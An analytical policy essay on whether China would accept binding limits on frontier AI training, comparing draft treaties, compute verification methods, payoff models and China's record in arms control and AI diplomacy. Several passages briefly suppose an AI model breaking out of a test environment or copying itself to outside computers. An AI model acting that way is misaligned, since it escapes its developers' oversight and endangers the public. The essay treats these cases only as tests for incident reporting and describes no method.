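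The evidence best supports a mixture of the first and third possibilities. Socialization changed some specialists but probably not the leaders, and this made little visible difference while the agreements on offer required China to give up little or only a moderate amount. The specialists later lost influence, so the people most likely to argue for restraint had little say when it required China to give up more. This conclusion could be wrong, because the deliberations that would test it remain secret. If records showed that leaders in the 1990s privately defended the test ban as right in itself, and that Xi's government later dropped that view, it would be more accurate to say that socialization wore off.

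## What binding frontier AI limits would cost and offer China

China has usually accepted agreements that required little of it and refused limits that might weaken its nuclear deterrent. It has accepted some of the agreements between these extremes and rejected others. Whether it would accept a limit on frontier AI depends on what the limit would forbid, how well other governments could verify compliance, and what China would get in return. No treaty sets such a limit, but researchers outside government have drafted proposals detailed enough to compare with past treaties.

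### What a limit could contain

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until this can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions of its technical body.

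The draft's main cap is on training, the computation that creates or improves a model. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the 10²⁴ limit to train its V3 model, so the cap would bar Chinese companies from training at a scale they have already reached. They could keep running their existing models but retrain them only slightly.

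Each country would have 120 days to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force against a project that broke these rules.

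A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other proposals make it easier to leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Finke would also give the first phase a fixed length, after which a new organization would set conditions for raising the cap.

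The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a third version called Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes it as a plan in which the two countries would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A government that expected its position to improve would probably prefer one of the versions with an end date to the Berkeley draft, under which joining would be close to irreversible.

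### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that declared chips were used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips. It describes six methods, each of which might eventually be enough by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could use these last three now, but the technical ones could probably be circumvented until engineers have done much more work on them.

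Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They also favor limiting data flow in and out of each group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. It therefore seems feasible to verify what happens at declared data centers if China lets foreign inspectors stay in some of its most valuable commercial buildings.

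Undeclared chips are harder to find, especially in small numbers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data center with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. Inspectors would also need a reliable starting count to compare with China's register. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate. Smuggling makes any count less certain. In December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about American chips smuggled into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

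Confidence in verification is weakest for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The draft would register only clusters at least twice that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need bigger, more visible experiments to advance the frontier. But small improvements accumulate. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to require any monitoring.

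The research ban is supposed to prevent this. Scher guesses that criminalizing such research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. He also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have to check what permitted models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. A secret project would also need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might report it.

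The methods that are ready soonest may be the ones Beijing would like least. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Chinese officials could easily see as a way for Washington to recruit spies. But China might welcome the draft's rule on challenge inspections, since it bargained hard to make inspections under the nuclear test ban difficult to approve. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first would be only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion but leave the other side without evidence.

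### The draft beside past treaties

| Provision | Draft AI treaty | Closest precedent | China's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | No training above 10²⁴ operations | A 1974 American–Soviet limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | Signed the ban on all nuclear tests; refuses limits on warheads |
| Register | Large chip clusters, within 120 days | American and Soviet declarations of where their strategic weapons were | Declares chemical plants but not warheads |
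| Factories | Inspectors track chips from production to installation | Inspectors at the gates of American and Soviet missile factories | Admits inspectors to chemical plants |
| Research | Ban on work toward superintelligence | Ban on developing biological weapons | Joined the ban, which has no inspectors |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours, if both governments agree | Chemical treaty, where three-quarters of the council must vote to stop one | Accepted the rule, but nobody has used it |
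| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of chips | Chemical treaty, with 90 days' notice | Accepted the 90-day rule |

Most of these provisions have precedents, but China has direct experience with only the milder ones. Scher and colleagues add that a precedent shows governments can agree to a provision, not that it will work for AI.

An AI limit would also restrict civilian industry more than earlier treaties did. Nuclear test explosions had almost no commercial use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit factories, but companies can still make and sell nearly all the products they want. A training cap would forbid the AI industry's next main product, although the draft allows specialized systems for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would reduce the loss.

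The army and the weapons laboratories were the main losers from the test ban, and the leadership could overrule them. Many more groups would lose from an AI limit, including private companies, their investors and local governments that have paid for data centers. In the 1980s Beijing had trouble controlling what its trading companies sold abroad. It would have fewer companies to watch under an AI limit, since few can afford thousands of AI chips, but those companies are important to its plans for economic growth.

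A secret violation could also matter sooner in AI than in nuclear arms. A few hidden warheads would hardly change the balance between countries that already have hundreds or thousands, but a hidden lead in AI might grow quickly if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan models a follower that is six months behind when both countries pause. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it cheats from the start, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because both countries keep adding chips in the meantime. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

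The danger of losing control of AI is the one difference that clearly favours a treaty. A secret warhead mainly threatens the other side, whereas a model that escaped its developers' control would also threaten the country that built it. Biological weapons are the nearest parallel, since an epidemic can spread back to the attacker. A government that took the danger of losing control seriously would have a reason to stop even if it did not trust its rival.

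### Freezing the gap or closing it

China would enter negotiations with far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still only about 12 percent of what Colossus 2 has now. The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller, about seven months by Finke's estimate.

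Chinese officials who remember the test ban have good reason to fear that a freeze would make this inferiority permanent. American companies could keep the better models they had trained before the treaty, and would have many more chips to run them on. The limits on chip research might be worse for China, because Huawei's chips are less advanced than Nvidia's and a ban on improving them would keep them behind.

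The opposing argument is that a common cap would take more from the country that is ahead. A data center fourteen times the size of China's would be a smaller advantage if nobody could use it to train a large model. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". After 1996 the United States could partly replace nuclear tests with expensive simulations, but their draft's research limits are meant to prevent an equivalent substitution in AI. The argument is strongest for a low cap that applies equally to both countries. A pause like the one in Plan A would leave each country where it was and so preserve the American lead while the pause lasted.

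China's choice would then depend on how its leaders expected the AI race to develop. With warheads, China could expect to have more of them if it delayed negotiations. Waiting is less obviously helpful with chips. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's total output of computing power will rise from roughly 0.5 percent of Nvidia's to roughly 1 percent, so China would be catching up in relative terms but would remain far behind.

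If AI progress stays gradual, Chinese leaders may think they can wait for their own chip industry. But if they expect AI to accelerate its own development within a few years, an equal cap would protect them from an American lead they could not close in time. Given the chip figures, a low common cap seems more attractive to China than a limit on warheads, and a pause at current levels seems about as unattractive as the test ban was. China could also bargain for better terms, since an AI treaty could not work without it.

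### What access to chips would change

The United States could offer to lift its export controls on AI chips. It has restricted sales to China since 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 officials began to review such sales case by case. By November Nvidia had nonetheless stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

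That month Washington also acted against Chinese companies' practice of renting time on chips in other countries that they could not legally buy, which TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the new rule came as Trump was preparing to meet Xi. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) reports that the American debate has since been about whether the controls are strict enough. An offer to lift them would therefore face strong opposition.

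Such an offer would be worth a lot to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 data centers like Horinger. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. China accepted this kind of trade in 1997, when it gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran that the NPT allowed, partly in the hope of getting American nuclear technology.

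But the same chips would make cheating easier. In Gan's model, a follower that starts a pause six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12, if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring such a follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States could reduce this risk by sending chips only to facilities that inspectors already watch. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how exported chips are used could replace some of the current bans. Under the Berkeley draft, chip sales between members would normally be approved, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

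China would gain chips but still depend on foreign equipment to make the best ones. It would also have to trust an American promise to keep selling chips, and US export policy has changed direction several times since 2022. A China that had joined mainly for the chips would have less reason to comply if Washington stopped selling them.

### When compliance pays

A simple example shows how a government with no attachment to the norm might still keep an AI limit. Suppose the United States is complying and China is deciding whether to cheat. All the numbers are invented:

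- If China complies, it scores 50.
- If it cheats and nobody finds out, it scores 50 plus some gain.
- If it gets caught, the United States resumes development, and China scores 20 in the race that follows.
- Whether or not it gets caught, cheating may cause a catastrophe that harms both countries, in which case China scores 0.

China's expected score from cheating is then:

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × [chance of detection × 20 + (1 − chance of detection) × (50 + gain)]

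With a gain of 30, a 30 percent chance of detection and no risk of catastrophe, cheating scores 62, so China cheats. Raising the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent lowers that score to 49.6, which makes compliance slightly better. The next table gives the lowest chance of detection at which compliance is at least as good as cheating.

| Gain from undetected cheating | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
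|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| 60 | 67% | 60% | 53% | 30% |

Where the table shows 0 percent, China would comply with no chance of being caught. In those cases, even a calculating government would comply unobserved, which elsewhere is the best evidence of an internalized norm. Compliance with an AI treaty could therefore be weaker evidence of China's values than compliance with the test ban.

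Inspectors do not need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, either. Three independent methods, each with a 20 percent chance of catching it, would together have a 49 percent chance. That would be enough for the middle row of the table if the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent, but the bottom row would require a risk of about 25 percent or more.

The example assumes that the United States complies. Suppose instead that it is cheating, and that China scores 10 if it holds back, 20 if it races, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If the American project alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, holding back has an expected score of 8. If a second project raises the total risk to 30 percent, racing has an expected score of 14, so China races. It would hold back only if racing pushed the total risk above 60 percent. The shared danger therefore gives China a much better reason to keep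 an agreement that the United States is honoring than to stop alone.

Gan reaches similar results with a more complete model, also using illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 in a race. A country that cheats risks losing 1.5 for the chance to gain 0.7, so about a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring, which must intensify as their chip stocks grow. In this example, they are willing to pay for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much, while Plan A's pause would last 60. Racing also remains a stable outcome in the model, because neither country gains by stopping alone.

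Gan also finds that a greater danger does not always help sustain a pause. A government that fears a race may be less tempted to cheat, but it is also less able to punish cheating. When Gan assumes that a race would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing. Its threat to resume development is therefore not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

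This calculation depends on how likely Chinese leaders believe a catastrophe is. If they thought the risk was zero and the gain from cheating was large, the United States would need a 67 percent chance of catching them to deter it, which seems out of reach for hidden research. If they thought the risk was 40 percent, a 30 percent chance of catching them would be enough. Chinese and foreign scientists could therefore strengthen compliance by convincing these leaders of the danger, though this would be persuasion about a fact rather than a norm.

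## What each reading predicts for an AI treaty, and what China's AI diplomacy shows so far

China's signature on an AI treaty would alone reveal little about its motives, since a purely calculating government might keep the treaty because it feared the technology, and a government that sincerely believed in restraint might refuse a treaty that left it exposed. The predictions of the socialization and instrumental readings differ more on how China would bargain, what it would do where inspectors could not see, and whether it would stay in the treaty once its position improved.

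### Predictions from the first talks onward

| Stage | Instrumental reading | Socialization reading |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | China attends, but stops when relations sour | China attends, and keeps coming when relations sour |
| Terms | Resists a pause that preserves the American lead | May accept a pause that leaves it behind if most other states want one |
| Signature | Signs if the treaty restricts the United States and pays | Signs if staying out would isolate it, or if leaders think the limit right |
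| Weak monitoring | Cheats if that pays, unless it fears a catastrophe | Complies if leaders believe in the rule, but may cheat if they want only approval |
| Stronger position | Demands a higher cap, or leaves | Stays, and seeks changes through the treaty's own procedures |

Both readings predict that China will attend talks, because talks require little of it, might reveal how far ahead American companies are, and give Chinese diplomats and specialists standing. China's behaviour after a quarrel would be better evidence of which reading is right. It stopped the nuclear talks of 2023 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the instrumental reading predicts that it would treat AI talks the same way.

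Both readings also predict that China will resist intrusive inspections. Even an official who wanted a limit would worry that foreign inspectors might copy a company's models or learn what the army uses its chips for. A request for American chips wouldn't prove much either, since a sincere government might ask for them too. If China walked away from an otherwise balanced treaty because Washington refused to sell them, that would be stronger evidence of instrumental motives.

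Both readings predict that China would stay out of an AI treaty if the United States did. In seven of the eight earlier decisions, China did what the other four recognized nuclear powers did, but Britain, France and Russia matter much less in AI. An American signature might be enough to persuade a government concerned with relative gains. Shame depends on a larger audience, so gain or fear would better explain China signing a deal with Washington that few other countries had asked for. The combined account, in which status tips the decision when the sacrifice is moderate, predicts that China would refuse any limit its strategists thought would endanger its nuclear deterrent.

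Harmless violations would be a better test of belief in the rule, since a calculating government that feared a catastrophe might comply even when unobserved. Suppose a Chinese company has a chip cluster slightly above the registration threshold and uses it only to run old models, so leaving it off the register endangers nobody. A government that complied only out of fear could ignore the omission, but one that had internalized the norm would make the company register.

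Both readings predict that China would keep to an equal cap while it remained behind, since such a cap protects the weaker side, so compliance in the first years would do little to show which reading is right. Their predictions would differ if Huawei then closed much of the gap with Nvidia. If China were complying only out of self-interest, it would probably start by demanding a higher cap or reading the text narrowly rather than leaving, because under the Berkeley draft it would lose its large chip clusters if it left.

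### A governance initiative and a new organization

In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. It says that AI should always remain under human control and that governments should test systems according to their risk. It also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold other countries back.

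The initiative proposes no cap and no inspections. China would give up nothing specific by following it, while the United States would have to drop its export controls on chips. The Global Security Initiative has the same imbalance. The passages on human control and testing are more useful because a future treaty could build on them, but most governments could endorse them without changing anything.

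In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Together with China, these account for all 29, so the United States is not a member. Agreements of this kind normally need ratification before they take effect.

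China says the organization will promote cooperation and global governance, which does not suggest that it would restrict anyone's models. The organization does give China a group whose approval it can win by sharing technology. If Chinese officials absorb the group's norms, they will probably learn more about fair access to AI than about restraint. The UN secretary-general's attendance at the signing also gave China some status.

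### The autonomous weapons China would ban

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the mines protocol China accepted in 1996. China was early to favour a binding agreement. According to a summary, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol and stressed human involvement.

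China later made clear how little such a protocol might forbid. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to ban weapons that have all five of these traits:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
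- They learn on their own and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

China first proposed these five traits in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, since it might attack their own troops and nobody could call it back. A drone that selected and attacked targets on its own would fall outside the ban as long as an operator could recall it. The working paper proposes regulating such weapons but would let each country choose its own measures.

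The experts who negotiate under the CCW use a much broader description in their working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts were describing what an agreement should cover, while China was describing what it should forbid, so the two are not fully comparable. Still, the recallable drone would fall within the experts' description and outside China's ban.

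In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako calls China's position comfortable and low in risk because it leaves out many systems that China is developing. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United Nations that it would support negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Like China's condition for joining talks on warheads, this condition sets no measurable threshold. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress toward an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

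On 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 members tasked their expert group with drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the CCW works by consensus. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

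China reportedly sided with the states willing to accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The evidence is second-hand, from a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The summary is also confusing, because it lists European and NATO states among the willing but describes Britain, France and Germany as resisting a binding law. If the summary is right about China, China was more open to a protocol than the other four recognized nuclear powers, which would be unusual. But the others' objections meant that China did not have to act on that position.

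The CCW's consensus rule lets China support a treaty in principle while another country blocks it, and in a November 2025 working paper China asked members to keep the rule. If the majority grew frustrated and wrote a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did for landmines, China would have to decide whether to join without being able to rely on another country's veto.

### American and Chinese understandings

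Biden and Xi reached the first understanding between leaders on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had already made the same promise in 2022. The Lima understanding required little of China, since no leader would willingly give a machine that choice. It also covers only the decision itself, so AI could still analyse the satellite warning that a leader has a few minutes to act on.

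Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the introduction to the specialists' comments calls the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. More definite steps followed in September, when Xi visited Washington.

| Date | Understanding | Basis | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries | AI's role in warning and advice |
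| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' published lists | What the dialogue should produce |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments' published lists | Which incidents count |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | An American official's account | How it would work, and which decisions it covers |

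None of these understandings limits the development of AI. The September commitments take up three sentences in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

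The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz also points out that nobody has explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's model broke out of a test environment, the company could not tell from the published texts whether Beijing had to report it.

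On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be more useful than a general exchange of views, because inspectors under any later treaty would need tests that both governments trusted. But the Chinese list from September does not mention testing.

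Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, at the gathering that also produced the three-way statement on nuclear risks. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

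The narrower promise would fit both China's existing position and American plans for autonomous weapons. So even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement may have required no change from either country.

### American restraint

Neither China nor the United States has offered a development limit, so China's failure to offer one should not be read as a refusal. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he also told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". In November Bessent described the lead of American companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

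A calculating China would not stop alone while Washington took this view. In the earlier payoff example, it would race an uncooperative United States unless racing made a catastrophe very likely. A socialized China would also have little reason to stop alone, because the norm it was supposed to absorb is mutual restraint, which the leading country is not practising. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

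Chinese officials do have language they could use to ask for an equal limit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In 2021, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers to show restraint in developing AI weapons and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, the South China Morning Post reported. A country that is behind has a strong reason to say this. The principle would restrict China only if it took the lead, and China has already used its dominance in chipmaking metals to apply pressure after proposing a rule against doing so.

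### Scientists, institutes and officials

The best signs of socialization come from scientists. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Their statement would restrict what companies may develop, unlike any of the understandings governments have reached.

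This meeting had most of the features that Johnston thinks make persuasion likely. It was small and technical, it included recognized authorities, and the participants had no gains to divide. But he thinks persuasion works best on officials whose leaders pay little attention to the subject, and Xi himself speaks about AI at summits. So Chinese officials in the AI dialogue probably have much less freedom to change their minds.

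At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control". His 2023 initiative already contained this idea, five months before the Beijing meeting. The timing therefore does not support the view that the scientists' concern spread to him, as "mutual security" spread from a small seminar to the foreign minister in 1997. The Communist Party also has its own reasons for wanting AI that obeys instructions, since an uncontrolled chatbot might spread ideas the Party forbids.

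China's approach to AI safety institutes looks more like mimicking. In February 2025 several Chinese research institutions presented a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and others. Copying this form gives China representatives to send to meetings. Like the arms control specialists of the 1980s, the new body might later argue for restraint inside the government, but its existence is not evidence that anyone powerful wants restraint.

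Chinese statements about cooperation are friendly but cautious. In a commentary on the May summit, Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation with the United States promising. In June China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that weapons should always remain under human control but called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). His view that the trend is irreversible leaves room for rules about use but very little for a ban on development.

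The signs of calculation are easier to find. When American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side used them to protest against American technology restrictions. In July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more American controls and thought these would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Commentators writing for a domestic audience may not reflect what the leaders think, but a government concerned with relative gains would see that interest the same way.

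After the September summit, Wang said the two leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The case for a limit on development depends mainly on a different danger, that companies will lose control of the systems they build. Xi's remark about human control comes closer to this danger, but neither he nor Wang proposed slowing development because of it.

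### Observations that would favour one reading

The incident channel may provide the earliest evidence. Suppose a model at a Chinese laboratory copied itself to outside computers and Beijing reported this before American intelligence found out. The report would embarrass China and reveal something about its abilities, so it would suggest that officials valued the arrangement for more than appearances. Beijing could also report the incident because it feared the escaped model, so a report about a contained incident would be better evidence of a norm. If Beijing used the channel only to complain about American models, or admitted only what Washington already knew, that would favour the instrumental reading.

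Washington will probably tighten its chip controls again or sell more arms to Taiwan. If Chinese delegates kept attending the dialogue and sharing test results afterwards, that would be another sign of socialization, because China's nuclear negotiators did not do this. If China suspended the talks and offered to resume them in exchange for chips, calculation would be the better explanation.

The autonomous weapons talks in 2027 and 2028 will test whether China keeps its five-trait definition. If China agreed to ban weapons with fewer than all five traits before the United States and Russia did, it would be accepting a restriction that its main rivals had refused, which it has hardly ever done. If it agreed only after they did, both readings could explain the change.

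China could also restrain its own companies without a treaty. If it published a rule, with penalties, against training models able to improve themselves, and the United States had no matching rule, that would be strong evidence that China's leaders believed in the danger. It would not show that they valued an international norm. The clearest evidence of that would be if Chinese companies led in AI and Beijing still asked for the equal limit that Wang's idea of fairness implies.
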